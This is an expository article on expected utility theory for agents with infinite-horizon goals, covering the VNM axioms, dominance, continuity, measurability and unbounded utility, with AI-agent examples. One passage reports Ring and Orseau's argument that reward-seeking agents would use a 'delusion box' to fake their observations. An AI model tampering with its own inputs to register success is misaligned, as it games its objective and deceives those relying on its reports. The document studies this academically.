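# Expected utility and infinite-horizon goals: what preferences over endless streams of actions require

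## What is an infinite-horizon goal, and what does expected utility theory say about goals?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of choice under uncertainty. In the theory, an agent has a utility, which is a number, for each outcome and a probability for each possible outcome of each option. It picks an option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form in the 1940s, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, by deriving the utilities from conditions on preferences. The textbook case is a single choice among gambles over a short list of prizes.

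Many agents, such as a robot's balance controller, alternate between moving and sensing with no final step. Theorists often model such an agent as running forever. Its goal can then concern the whole endless course of events, such as that a lamp keeps coming on or that wages are high on average in the long run. This is an infinite-horizon goal, which ranks endless sequences of actions and observations. It is not obvious that such a goal can be represented by assigning each sequence a number and averaging those numbers, weighted by probability.

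### Agents, environments and histories

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the usual model of an ongoing interaction. At each time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and the environment returns an observation oₜ. In the simplest version, both come from finite sets. The first t steps form a finite history a₁o₁…aₜoₜ, and a process that never stops produces an infinite history. A policy gives the probability of each possible next action after every finite history. An environment gives the probability of each possible next observation after every finite history and action. Both may depend on the entire past.

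Leike explains that a robot's actions move motors and send data packets, and its observations come from cameras and other sensors. He also notes that it is a simplification to treat the agent and the environment as separate and interacting only through actions and observations. This assumption suits a chess program better than a robot whose computer is part of the world it acts on.

Multiplying the odds step by step gives the probability of any finite opening, with π for the policy and μ for the environment:

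P(a₁o₁a₂o₂…) = π(a₁) × μ(o₁ | a₁) × π(a₂ | a₁o₁) × μ(o₂ | a₁o₁a₂) × …

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gives an example with two actions, a and b, and two observations, 0 and 1. The environment returns 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. If the policy is deterministic and plays a, a, b, the history (a,1,a,0,b,1) has probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. In a modified version, the agent tosses a fair coin between a and b at every step, and b produces a 1 only half the time. The same history then has probability (0.5 × 0.8) × (0.5 × 0.2) × (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.01. The four ways of extending (a,1,a,0) by one step have probabilities 0.016, 0.004, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.04, the probability of (a,1,a,0).

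When the probabilities of finite openings fit together in this way, Carathéodory's extension theorem, a standard result of measure theory, gives exactly one probability distribution over infinite histories. (Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, use the same theorem for interactions that may end.) So a policy and an environment together determine a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over outcomes, which here are infinite histories.

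In the coin-tossing case, each infinite history has probability zero, and only sets of histories, such as all those that begin with (a,1), can have positive probability. Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, defines a claim as true with probability 1 when the histories on which it fails form a set of probability zero. The coin-tossing agent eventually plays b with probability 1, even though it plays a forever in some infinite histories.

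A utility function assigns a real number to each outcome. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of these numbers, weighted by the lottery's probabilities. This average is a sum if there are finitely many outcomes and an integral if the lottery is spread over infinite histories.

### The axioms and the theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not assume that agents carry utilities around. They started from preferences between lotteries. Write A ≿ B if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and pA + (1−p)C for the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state the four VNM axioms as follows, for lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes:

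- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A. If both hold, the agent is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
- Independence: A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≿ pB + (1−p)C, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if A ≿ B ≿ C, then for some p the agent is indifferent between B and pA + (1−p)C.

The theorem is that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that A ≿ B exactly when A's expected utility is at least as high as B's. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales.

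To construct a utility function over finitely many outcomes, we assign utility 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. For any outcome x in between, continuity implies that there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between x and a gamble with chance p of the best outcome and 1−p of the worst. The utility of x is p. Independence then lets us replace each outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble, which reduces the lottery to a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes. For example, if chocolate is best, an apple is worst, and a banana has utility 0.6, then a fair coin toss between the banana and the apple is as good as a 0.3 chance of chocolate and a 0.7 chance of the apple, so its expected utility is 0.3. With a little more work, the construction extends to infinitely many outcomes, provided that each lottery involves only finitely many of them. Lotteries over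 infinitely many outcomes, like the coin-tossing agent's, need further conditions.

People have disputed the axioms. Completeness rules out having no view about a pair of options, and Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as a pair that may resist comparison. They also mention Robert Aumann's 1962 version of the theory, which drops the axiom. Independence met with scepticism early on. The axioms also don't specify what an outcome is, and for endless goals this omission is at least as important as those disputes.

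### States, finite histories and infinite histories

An outcome could be a momentary state of the world, such as the final position on a chessboard, or it could be a finite or infinite history. The theorem applies in the same way to all of these, as long as the lotteries are of the kind it requires.

Schwarz (2024), in *Aggregating utility across time*, argues that a momentary state leaves out too much to serve as the outcome an agent values. A chess player, for example, may prefer some games to others even when both end in victory. He also rejects a popular alternative in AI, which gives each stage its own utility and adds them up. On that approach, a life of eleven stages worth 1 each is better than a life of one stage worth 10, by 11 to 10. But if 2 is subtracted from the value of every stage, the totals become −11 and 8, and the shorter life is better. The ranking therefore depends on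 where the zero is placed, which is supposed to be arbitrary. Schwarz concludes that the outcome should be the entire sequence of stages, and that its utility need not break down into utilities for each stage.

The choice of zero causes less trouble for endless histories than his example suggests. They all have the same number of steps, so under a fixed discount, subtracting 2 from the value of every stage lowers every total by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. This still assumes that a history's value can be split into stages.

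It is convenient to take finite histories as the outcomes. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) makes every interaction exactly n steps long and treats the histories of length n as complete. With two actions and two observations there are 4ⁿ of these, a finite number, so the theorem applies as it stands. Bowling and colleagues also take finite histories as outcomes, but of any length. To compare policies in an endless process, they count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some step N onwards, the agent always weakly prefers the lottery over histories that the first policy has produced so far to the one that the second has produced. They present this as one simple way, among several, of handling infinite sequences.

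The rule can leave policies unranked. Suppose an agent ranks histories of equal length by total wages. One policy earns ½ at every step. Another earns 1 at the first step, 0 for the next two, 1 for the next four, 0 for the next eight, and so on in blocks of doubling length. The second policy's average wage swings between about ⅔ and ⅓ forever, so neither policy stays ahead, and neither counts as at least as good as the other. The agent's preferences over policies are therefore incomplete, even though its preferences over finite histories of equal length are complete.

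With infinite histories as outcomes this cannot happen: each policy yields one lottery, and a complete ranking of lotteries ranks the policies too. The cost is that the agent must have preferences between things that nobody ever finishes living through. (The choice between states and histories also matters to arguments about AI, because a utility function over whole histories can fit much more behaviour.)

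### Four goals

How much of an infinite history a goal depends on varies a great deal. Suppose first that an agent wants to press a certain button at least once, no matter when. An infinite history has utility 1 if it contains a press and 0 if it does not, so a policy's expected utility is simply the probability that a press ever occurs. A finite history can settle success, since one press is enough and nothing later undoes it. No finite history can settle failure, because the press may still come. As Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, observe about "eventually" goals in general, establishing a violation can require the entire sequence. What is at stake in the far future therefore depends on the past: nothing after a press, everything before one. (Goals of the form "never let the pole fall" turn this round, and a finite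 history can settle only failure.)

Keeping a lamp lit infinitely often is a harder case, because no finite history settles whether the goal is met. A lamp that has been dark for a million steps may still come on infinitely often, and one that has been lit for a million steps may go out for good. This is also a tail goal, meaning that changing any finite number of steps at the start doesn't affect whether it is met.

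Yang and colleagues classify such goals using a scheme that Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli proposed in 1987. The button goal is in the "guarantee" class and the lamp goal is in the "recurrence" class. The narrowest class, "finitary", contains goals whose outcome is always settled within some fixed number of steps, such as pressing the button within the first hundred steps. They call every goal outside the finitary class "infinite-horizon", so an agent that runs forever does not have an infinite-horizon goal if its goal is always settled after a hundred steps.

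A goal about wages can be met to different degrees. Suppose the agent receives a wage between 0 and 1 at each step and values a history at w₁ + γw₂ + γ²w₃ + …, where γ is a discount factor below 1. With γ = 0.9, the total lies between 0 and 10, and after n steps all remaining wages can add at most 10 × 0.9ⁿ. After 44 steps that is less than 0.1, or one per cent of the range. With γ = 0.99, this takes 459 steps. Leike calls this number of steps the effective horizon. It need not stay constant. If the weight of step t falls as 1/t², the one-per-cent horizon is roughly 99 times the agent's current age, so the agent looks further ahead as it gets older.

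A finite history may not determine the exact total, but a long enough one determines it to any desired precision. If the goal is a total of at least 5, some finite history shows whether the goal is met, unless the total is exactly 5, in which case the question may never be settled. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) define the general property in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*. For every tolerance, there is a number of steps H such that any two histories that agree for the first H steps have values within that tolerance of each other. A utility function with this property is continuous, meaning that changes late enough in a history have little effect on its value, whereas the continuity axiom concerns small changes in probability.

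The long-run average wage is the limit of (w₁ + … + wₙ)/n as n grows. A finite history doesn't narrow down this limit at all. After a million steps without pay, it can still be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the long-run average behaves more like the lamp than like the discounted sum. The limit may not exist, as with the wages in doubling blocks. A common fix is to use the lowest level to which the average keeps returning, which is ⅓ in that example. Of the four utilities, only the discounted sum is continuous.

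### Endless, long, and of unknown length

The length of a process alone does not cause these difficulties. If the millionth step is known to be the last, there are finitely many histories, there is a last chance to press the button, and no lamp comes on infinitely often. The average wage is the total divided by a million, and every step counts towards it.

In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, Poole and Mackworth (2017) distinguish an indefinite horizon from an infinite one. An agent with an indefinite horizon looks ahead a finite number of stages but doesn't know in advance how many, as when it travels somewhere without knowing how many steps the trip will take. An infinite-horizon planner "plans on going on forever", and their example is the stabilisation module of a legged robot.

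An agent may also be unsure whether its interaction will ever end. Wyeth and Hutter study agents whose beliefs can assign a probability of less than 1 to the interaction continuing. If we interpret the missing probability as a chance of death, the agent needs utilities for histories that end as well as for those that don't. In one of their examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. If successive steps are weighted ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, always taking action 1 has a value of 1. Always taking action 2 has a value of ⅔, though its value would be 2 if the interaction were sure to continue.

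Such cases fit the endless set-up if we add an observation "stopped" that repeats forever. With rewards, this means that the agent gets zero at every step after the end, so it now matters where zero lies on the reward scale, much as in Schwarz's example. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work by Martin, Everitt and Hutter in which agents with negative rewards become suicidal, because the zero they get after stopping is better than any reward they could get by continuing.

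### What the history records

Authors who agree on histories still differ over which features of them should count. AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, maximises expected discounted reward, and the reward arrives as part of what the agent perceives. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, whose definitions Hibbard reviews, also considered a goal-seeking agent with a utility that depends on observations alone: it scores 1 at the step where it reaches its goal, with weight 2⁻ᵗ. (That is a button goal with impatience added, since an early success beats a late one.)

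Ring and Orseau argued that agents of both kinds would use a "delusion box" if they had one. This device alters the agent's observations, so the agent would perceive high reward or an achieved goal whatever the state of the world. Hibbard remarks that their arguments are not complete proofs, but he takes the problem seriously.

Hibbard's own definition, submitted in 2011, uses histories of both actions and observations. Each finite history h has a utility u(h) between 0 and 1, and weighting the utility at each step, with weights that have a finite sum, gives a value for the whole future. This resembles the discounted wage, except that each period's "wage" may depend on everything that has happened so far. He then makes utility depend on the world rather than only on the agent's perceptions. The agent learns a model of its environment, and the utility function scores each possible history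 z of the model's internal states together with h. The utility u(h) is the average of these scores, weighted by the probability of each z given h. For example, suppose the score is 1 when a lamp in the next room is on and 0 otherwise. If the model gives a 0.9 probability that the lamp is on, u(h) is 0.9, even though the agent can't see it. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, whose condition he cares about while they are out of sight and he believes they are resting in the kitchen.

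He acknowledges that the designer must describe the lamp, or the dogs, before the agent has learned any model, and that the description may match nothing in the model it learns. He also supports the claim that such agents avoid self-delusion with two examples, but offers no general proof. The proposal changes the form of the utility function less than it might seem to, because once the agent has averaged over its model, u(h) is again a function of actions and observations. A utility function on infinite histories can therefore represent a concern for the unseen world, to the extent that the agent's model of that world is accurate.

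## Which axioms yield an expected utility over infinite histories?

In the VNM theorem, the value of a lottery is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. This works when finitely many outcomes share all the probability. But if an agent tosses a fair coin at every step and acts on the result, every single history has probability zero, so the sum is zero whatever the utilities are. An average over such a lottery has to use the probabilities of sets of histories instead. The VNM axioms don't require an agent to rank these lotteries by that average.

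### Probabilities for sets of histories

Wyeth and Hutter start from cylinder sets. A cylinder set contains all the infinite histories that share a given finite opening, and its probability is the probability of that opening. Few goals are single cylinder sets, but we can build most goals from cylinder sets by applying "and", "or" and "not" countably many times.

Suppose the agent presses a button whenever its coin lands heads. The first press comes at step 1 with probability ½, at step 2 with probability ¼, and so on. Only one of these events can happen, so the probability that the agent ever presses the button is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. Now suppose the lamp lights at step t with probability 1/t², independently of the past. The probability that it ever lights after step n is at most 1/(n+1)² + 1/(n+2)² + …, which is less than 1/n. If the lamp lights infinitely often, it lights after step n for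 every n. The probability that it lights infinitely often is therefore less than 1/n for every n, so it is zero.

Both calculations rely on countable additivity, which says that if countably many events are mutually exclusive, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Carathéodory's theorem gives a unique extension from openings to infinite histories only because the extension must be countably additive. Finite additivity alone allows other extensions. For example, if a policy never presses the button, the probability of no press in the first n steps is 1 for every n. A finitely additive extension can match all these probabilities and still assign probability 1 to a press occurring at some step, while assigning probability 0 to the first press occurring at any particular step.

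This matters because Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, which derives both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences, guarantees only finite additivity. Kenneth Arrow obtained countable additivity in 1970 by adding an axiom called monotone continuity, which *Disappointment concordance and duet expectiles* (2024) describes. Suppose the agent strictly prefers X to Y, and take a shrinking sequence of events such that no history belongs to all of them. The axiom requires the agent to still prefer X to Y after we replace X's result with a fixed outcome on a late enough event in the sequence. The events "a press occurs, but none in the first n steps" form such a sequence. Under the strange extension, each of them has probability 1, so a bad replacement outcome also has probability 1 however late the event, and the axiom fails.

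The utility function u must also be measurable, which means that "u exceeds b" is an event with a probability for every b. The expectation depends on these probabilities. When u is never negative, Wyeth and Hutter write the expectation as the integral, over all b ≥ 0, of the probability that u exceeds b.

Measurability does exclude some utility functions. Suppose a goal depends on whether the number of heads is even. In a finite sequence of tosses, changing any one toss flips the answer. The axiom of choice, a standard assumption of set theory, guarantees that some function on endless sequences, with values 0 and 1, also flips whenever one toss changes. This function has no expectation under fair tosses. If it had one, the probability of utility 1 would be ½ given any opening sequence of tosses, because swapping heads and tails at the next toss exchanges the histories of utility 1 with those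 of utility 0 and leaves all probabilities unchanged. An event whose probability is the same given every opening is independent of everything that the openings together determine, including itself. Its probability p would therefore have to equal p², which is impossible if p is ½.

The measurability requirement is mild. The button, lamp, discounted-wage and average-wage utilities all meet it, as does any goal we can build from openings in countably many steps.

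### A preference that satisfies the axioms and has no utility function

If we apply the four VNM axioms to all lotteries over infinite histories, they still deliver something. As Spinu and Wakker (2012), in *Expected Utility without Continuity*, recall, such preferences have a representation V that gives each lottery a number and is linear:

V(pA + (1−p)B) = pV(A) + (1−p)V(B).

Let u(h) be the value of getting history h for certain. For a lottery over finitely many histories, repeated use of linearity shows that V is the probability-weighted sum of the u(h). But endless coin-tossing is not a mixture of finitely many sure histories, so linearity does not tie its value to the u(h). Spinu and Wakker write that V is "in principle free to choose" on such lotteries.

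It takes little ingenuity to exploit this freedom. Any lottery P splits into two parts: the histories that have positive probability on their own, and a diffuse part, in which each single history has probability zero. Let D(P) be the probability of the diffuse part. It is 0 for a sure history, 1 for endless coin-tossing, and ½ for a lottery that yields a fixed history with probability ½ and endless coin-tossing otherwise. Now take any bounded, measurable u and any number c other than zero, and let

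V(P) = (expected value of u under P) + c × D(P).

When we mix two lotteries, their diffuse parts mix in the same proportions, so D is linear and therefore V is too. Any preference with a linear representation satisfies all four axioms. Completeness and transitivity hold because V assigns each lottery a real number, and independence and continuity follow from V's linearity.

Yet V is not the expectation of any utility function. If it were the expectation of some v, then v(h) = V(h) = u(h) for every history h, because a sure history has no diffuse part. The value of endless coin-tossing would then be the expected value of u, but V adds c to that. No other linear representation of the same preferences is an expectation either, because it differs from V only in its zero and unit.

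In the oddest case, u = 0 for every history and c = 1. The agent is then indifferent between all histories, but it prefers endless coin-tossing to every history that the coin-tossing could produce. In an environment that always returns the same observation, tossing a coin forever has value 1, but tossing it for a million steps and then repeating one action forever has value 0, because that policy leads to one of finitely many histories.

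The same bonus makes no difference in a noisy environment. In Hibbard's example, the observations are random whatever the agent does, so every policy produces a fully diffuse lottery and receives the same c, and the agent ranks policies exactly as an expected-utility maximiser would. But the axioms also allow a worse case, in which one utility function, u, scores the histories that individually have positive probability and another, w, scores the diffuse part. The resulting V is still linear. If u rises with wages and w falls with them, the agent prefers well-paid histories when it compares sure ones, but in the noisy environment it would work to be paid as little as possible. We couldn't predict its behaviour there from its preferences between sure histories, or between all finite lotteries over them.

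Delbaen, Drapeau and Kupper (2011), in *A von Neumann–Morgenstern Representation Result without Weak Continuity Assumption*, give another example, adapted from a textbook by Föllmer and Schied. Outcomes are positive sums of money, and the value of a lottery is the limit, as t grows, of t² times the probability of winning at least t. They consider only lotteries for which this limit exists. Every lottery with a maximum prize, including every sure sum, has value 0. A lottery that pays at least t with probability 1/t², for every t ≥ 1, has value 1. This agent, too, prefers a lottery to every prize it could pay, but here the preference depends only on the probabilities of arbitrarily large prizes.

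### Countable independence and dominance

One fix is to extend independence to mixtures of infinitely many terms. Suppose A₁ is at least as good as B₁, A₂ is at least as good as B₂, and so on. Countable independence then requires that any mixture of the A's be at least as good as the mixture of the B's with the same probabilities. David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick used an axiom of this kind in 1954.

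The agent in the money example violates countable independence. If the prizes are restricted to whole numbers and the lottery pays at least n with probability 1/n², the lottery is a countable mixture of sure prizes, each exactly as good as a prize of 1. Countable independence then requires the lottery to be exactly as good as a prize of 1, but the agent gives it a higher value.

An agent with the diffuse bonus still satisfies countable independence, however, because D is linear even for countable mixtures. The axiom ties a lottery's value to the values of its possible histories only when there are countably many of them. Endless coin-tossing could produce uncountably many histories, and no countable mixture of them is equivalent to it.

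The dominance axiom also constrains lotteries like endless coin-tossing. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) state that if a lottery L is certain to yield an outcome at least as good as M, then L is at least as good as M, and if L is certain to yield an outcome no better than M, then L is no better than M. M may itself be a lottery. For the agent that is indifferent between all histories, endless coin-tossing is certain to yield a history exactly as good as any fixed one. Both halves of the axiom therefore apply, and the agent must be indifferent between coin-tossing and the fixed history, which rules out the bonus for coin-tossing.

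In fact dominance excludes every departure from expected utility when u is bounded and measurable. Set the zero and unit so that the worst history has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, and divide the histories into ten bands: utility from 0 to 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.2, and so on. Any lottery P is then a mixture of at most ten lotteries, one for each band that has positive probability, and V(P) is the corresponding mixture of their values. The lottery for the band from 0.3 to 0.4 is certain to yield something at least as good as a 0.3 chance of the best history (and the worst otherwise), and no better than a 0.4 chance. By dominance its value lies between 0.3 and 0.4. So does its expected utility. The same holds in every band, so V(P) differs from the expected utility of P by at most 0.1. With a thousand bands the difference is at most 0.001, and since we may use as many as we like, there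 is no difference. (Measurability enters here, because each band needs a probability.)

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call this axiom the sure-thing principle, a name most authors use for a different condition. They trace the axiom to Savage, whose version is his seventh postulate, P7. Spinu and Wakker report that, given the other assumptions, a counterpart of P7 is equivalent to stochastic dominance when probabilities are countably additive. When probabilities are only finitely additive, the counterpart is stronger than stochastic dominance, which is too weak to yield expected utility.

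Fishburn (1975), in *Unbounded Expected Utility*, gave axioms that don't force utility to be bounded. He uses dominance only for comparisons with sure outcomes, and adds a truncation condition. If the agent strictly prefers a lottery to one over finitely many outcomes, there must be some level x such that the lottery is still at least as good as the finite one after all prizes above x are removed and the remaining probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The preference therefore can't depend entirely on ever more remote prizes, as it does in the money example. A matching condition covers lotteries that the agent considers worse than a finite one. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, turned a condition of this sort into a general method for extending finite representations to infinite ones.

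These results also assume that the agent has preferences over a wide range of lotteries. Splitting P into bands, for example, requires preferences about "P, given that its utility falls between 0.3 and 0.4". Some policy in some environment produces this lottery, since any probability distribution over histories can be factored into probabilities of actions and probabilities of observations. But often no policy produces it in the agent's actual environment, because the agent can't condition on future chance events. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, objects that arbitrary lotteries over streams are "entirely hypothetical", because the agent never makes such choices. The agent's choices between its available policies aren't enough to check dominance for most pairs of lotteries.

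Dominance is compelling if the history contains everything the agent cares about, because whichever history results, the agent has something at least as good as the alternative and so has nothing to regret. Someone who prefers endless coin-tossing could reply that she values the openness of the process, which none of the histories contains. Pitis raises a similar problem about risk. If an agent might have entered a difficult region but didn't, it is unclear whether to judge the history by what happened or by what could have happened. Dominance commits the agent to judging by what happened. It is therefore partly a condition of rationality and partly a decision about what counts as an outcome, and someone who rejects it because she disagrees with that decision need not be confused.

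### Continuity in the lottery

Economists have often assumed weak continuity instead. *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions* (2023) points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem uses only the possibility of mixing lotteries, with no notion of one outcome being near another. Weak continuity adds one. For infinite histories built from finitely many actions and observations, two lotteries are close if they give nearly the same probabilities to all openings up to some late step. The axiom is that if lotteries P₁, P₂, … converge to P in this sense, and each is at least as good as Q, then P is at least as good as Q, and likewise for "no better than". The usual reference is Jean-Michel Grandmont's *Continuity properties of a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility* (1972). As Delbaen and colleagues state the result, weak continuity together with the VNM axioms gives an expected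 utility with a bounded, continuous utility function.

On infinite histories, we can prove this by approximating a lottery P with lotteries over finitely many histories. For each opening of length n, we pick one history that begins with it and give that history the opening's whole probability. The resulting lottery Pₙ covers finitely many histories, so by the ordinary theorem its value V(Pₙ) is its expected utility. As n grows, Pₙ converges to P, so V(Pₙ) converges to V(P) by weak continuity. Because u is continuous, the expected utility of Pₙ also converges to that of P, so V(P) is the expected utility of P. The diffuse bonus violates weak continuity because tossing for n steps and then stopping earns no bonus for any n, but tossing forever does.

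A history that is certain to occur is also a lottery, so weak continuity rules out every utility function that is not continuous. Of the four goals, it allows only the discounted wage, while dominance allows all four. The button goal violates weak continuity, as the following example shows. Let hₙ be the history with a single press, at step n. These histories converge to the history with no press, but each has utility 1, while the limit has utility 0.

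Delbaen and colleagues regard weak continuity as mainly a technical requirement and question whether rationality demands it. For lotteries over an interval of real numbers, they replace it with monotonicity, which says that one lottery is at least as good as another if, for every level, it has at least as high a chance of exceeding that level. When the agent has preferences over all such lotteries, the axioms then yield an expected utility with a bounded utility function that never falls as the outcome rises but may jump. Their theorem covers an agent that considers only its total discounted wage and wants that total to reach 5, even though its utility jumps at 5. The money example is also monotone, but the theorem doesn't cover it because its domain leaves out many lotteries. Spinu and Wakker add that it is hard to say what observations would test a continuity axiom once other axioms are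 in place, so calling the axiom "merely technical" understates what it assumes.

### From finite histories to endless ones

Bowling and colleagues avoid lotteries over infinite histories with their rule that the better policy must stay at least level from some step onwards. The rule leaves policies unranked even when their rewards are much more regular than wages in doubling blocks. Let the agent rank histories of equal length by undiscounted total reward, and compare two deterministic policies:

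| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy: reward | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| First policy: total | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Second policy: reward | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Second policy: total | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Difference in totals | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The lead changes hands at every step, so neither policy counts as at least as good as the other. Bowling and colleagues prove that if the long-run averages exist and differ, the policy with the higher average eventually stays ahead. If the averages are equal, a difference in bias values also decides the ranking, where the bias value is the limit of the total reward minus n times the average. Here both averages are 1, and neither bias value exists, because each policy's total minus n alternates between 0 and −1 forever. Utilities on infinite histories would rank the pair. By long-run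 average the policies are equally good, and with a discount factor γ the first is better by (1−γ)/(1+γ), or about 0.05 when γ is 0.9.

The rule can also break the VNM continuity axiom. Suppose a finite history has utility 1 if it contains a press of the button and 0 otherwise. Policy A presses at once, B tosses a coin at every step until it lands heads and then presses, and C never presses. After n steps their expected utilities are 1, 1 − 2⁻ⁿ and 0, so A beats B and B beats C. Continuity requires some mixture of A and C to be exactly as good as B, but none is. A mixture that gives A probability p below 1 has expected utility p at every step, so B eventually overtakes it. If p equals 1, the mixture is just A, which beats B. This doesn't contradict Bowling and colleagues' theorem, which imposes the axioms on lotteries over finite histories, not on policies. The example shows that the axioms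 can hold for every finite stretch of a process and fail for the process as a whole. Judged by their infinite histories, A and B are equally good, because a press occurs with probability 1 under both.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh apply the VNM theorem to finite histories, define the utility of each infinite history as the limit of the utilities of its openings, and value a policy by the expectation of that limit. The limit exists for the button goal, because the utility of an opening changes at most once. They note that the limit may fail to exist, and they assume that the required values exist for their result about optimal policies. In the example with alternating leads, both totals grow without bound, so neither history gets a utility.

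A more basic obstacle is that some perfectly good utility functions on infinite histories are not limits of this kind. Suppose utilities were assigned to finite histories so that their limit was 1 if the lamp lit infinitely often and 0 otherwise. Then there would be a history in which the lamp stays dark until the utility of the opening falls below ⅓, stays lit until it rises above ⅔, and keeps alternating in this way forever. Each phase must end, because staying dark forever would bring the utility to 0 and staying lit forever would bring it to 1. The lamp lights infinitely often in this history, but the utilities of its openings have no limit. So no assignment of utilities to finite histories yields the lamp goal by this method. One could instead score each opening by whether the lamp is lit at its last step and take the highest score that keeps recurring, but preferences between finite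 histories don't justify combining the scores in that way.

Pitis attaches utilities to policies. In his framework an outcome is a starting state together with everything the agent would do from then on, and he applies the VNM theorem to lotteries over finitely many of these. To connect the finite with the infinite he adds an axiom called horizon continuity. Let the agent follow policy π for n steps and some other policy afterwards. As n grows, the utility of doing this must converge to the utility of following π forever. Pitis compares the axiom to "countable transitivity", a condition that Matthew Sobel proposed in 1975. (Bowling and colleagues attach the two names the other way round.)

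Horizon continuity lets Pitis move from "following π for n steps before switching back is never worse", for every n, to "following π forever is not worse". It also excludes the agent that values tossing a coin forever at 1 and tossing it for any finite number of steps at 0. But like weak continuity, it excludes the button, lamp and average-wage goals too. If π never presses the button and the other policy presses it at once, then following π for n steps and switching has utility 1 for every n, while following π forever has utility 0. The lamp and average-wage goals violate the axiom when π does its best forever and the other policy does nothing, because switching, however late, brings the value down to 0. Pitis calls the axiom a mild version of impatience. It is mild in that it constrains policies rather than single histories, so a history with probability zero may have unbounded reward,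 but it still rules out wanting the button pressed at some time, no matter when.

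## Can utility be unbounded when the future never ends?

The button, lamp and wage goals from the first section all have bounded utility. The argument from dominance to expected utility also assumed a best and a worst history. An endless process can break that assumption, because small rewards in each period can add up to any total. Suppose an agent earns 1 a day until it stops, and values a history by its total earnings, without discounting later days. A history of n working days is worth n, so utility has no upper bound.

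### How expectations diverge

Discounting doesn't always keep the total finite. Suppose the wage starts at 1 and grows by 4 per cent a period, and the discount factor is 0.97. Each period's discounted wage is 0.97 × 1.04 = 1.0088 times the one before, so the sum diverges. If the wage grows by 3 per cent, the ratio is 0.9991 and the sum is 1/0.0009, or about 1,111. The sum is finite only if growth is below about 3.09 per cent. An agent that assigns a one-in-a-million probability to permanent growth of 4 per cent, and the rest to 3 per cent, has an infinite expected total.

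With 4 per cent growth the endless history has no finite value, so the discounted total isn't a utility function on all infinite histories. But an expectation can diverge even if every history has a finite value. Drop the discounting and let 0.97 be the probability that the process survives from one period to the next. With probability 1 the process eventually stops, which leaves a finite total. The expected total is still 1 + 1.0088 + 1.0088² + …, which is infinite. (The history that never stops has probability zero, so we can give it any value we like.)

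A simpler example is a process that stops each day with probability ½ and is worth 2ⁿ if it stops on day n. Its expected value is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite, although half of all runs are worth only 2 and only one run in 512 is worth more than 1,000. This is the St Petersburg gamble, which originally had prizes in money. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, discuss a variant from Mark Colyvan, the "Petrograd" gamble, which pays one unit more in every case. It is better however the coin lands, but its expectation is also infinite, so a comparison of expectations doesn't favour it.

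If values can also be arbitrarily low, there may be no expectation at all. In the Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in 2004, the value of stopping on day n is 2ⁿ/n if n is odd and −2ⁿ/n if n is even. Multiplying by the probabilities gives

1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …

The series 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + … adds up to about 0.69 in this order. If we take one positive term and then two negative ones, 1 − ½ − ¼ + ⅓ − ⅙ − ⅛ + …, we get half as much, and other orders can give any total we choose. A lottery specifies the probability of each outcome, but not the order in which to add the outcomes' probability-weighted utilities.

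### Why the axioms force a bound

Suppose an agent's preferences over all lotteries with countably many outcomes satisfy the four VNM axioms and dominance. Then its utilities for single histories must have an upper bound, because without one we could derive a contradiction.

1. Choose a history h₀ and set its utility to 0. Then choose h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, such that hₙ has utility at least 2ⁿ.
2. Let S be the lottery that yields hₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ. Let Sₙ be the same lottery with h₀ in place of every history after hₙ. Since Sₙ has finitely many outcomes, the VNM theorem applies to it, and its expected utility is at least n.
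3. S and Sₙ differ only in what happens after hₙ, where S is certain to yield something better than h₀. By dominance and independence, S is at least as good as Sₙ, for every n.
4. S is therefore better than h₁, which is better than h₀. So continuity requires some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between h₁ and the mixture pS + (1−p)h₀.
5. There is no such p. If p is 0, the mixture is h₀, which is worse than h₁. If p is positive, the mixture is at least as good as pSₙ + (1−p)h₀, whose expected utility is at least pn. For large enough n this exceeds the utility of h₁, so the mixture is better than h₁, however small p is.

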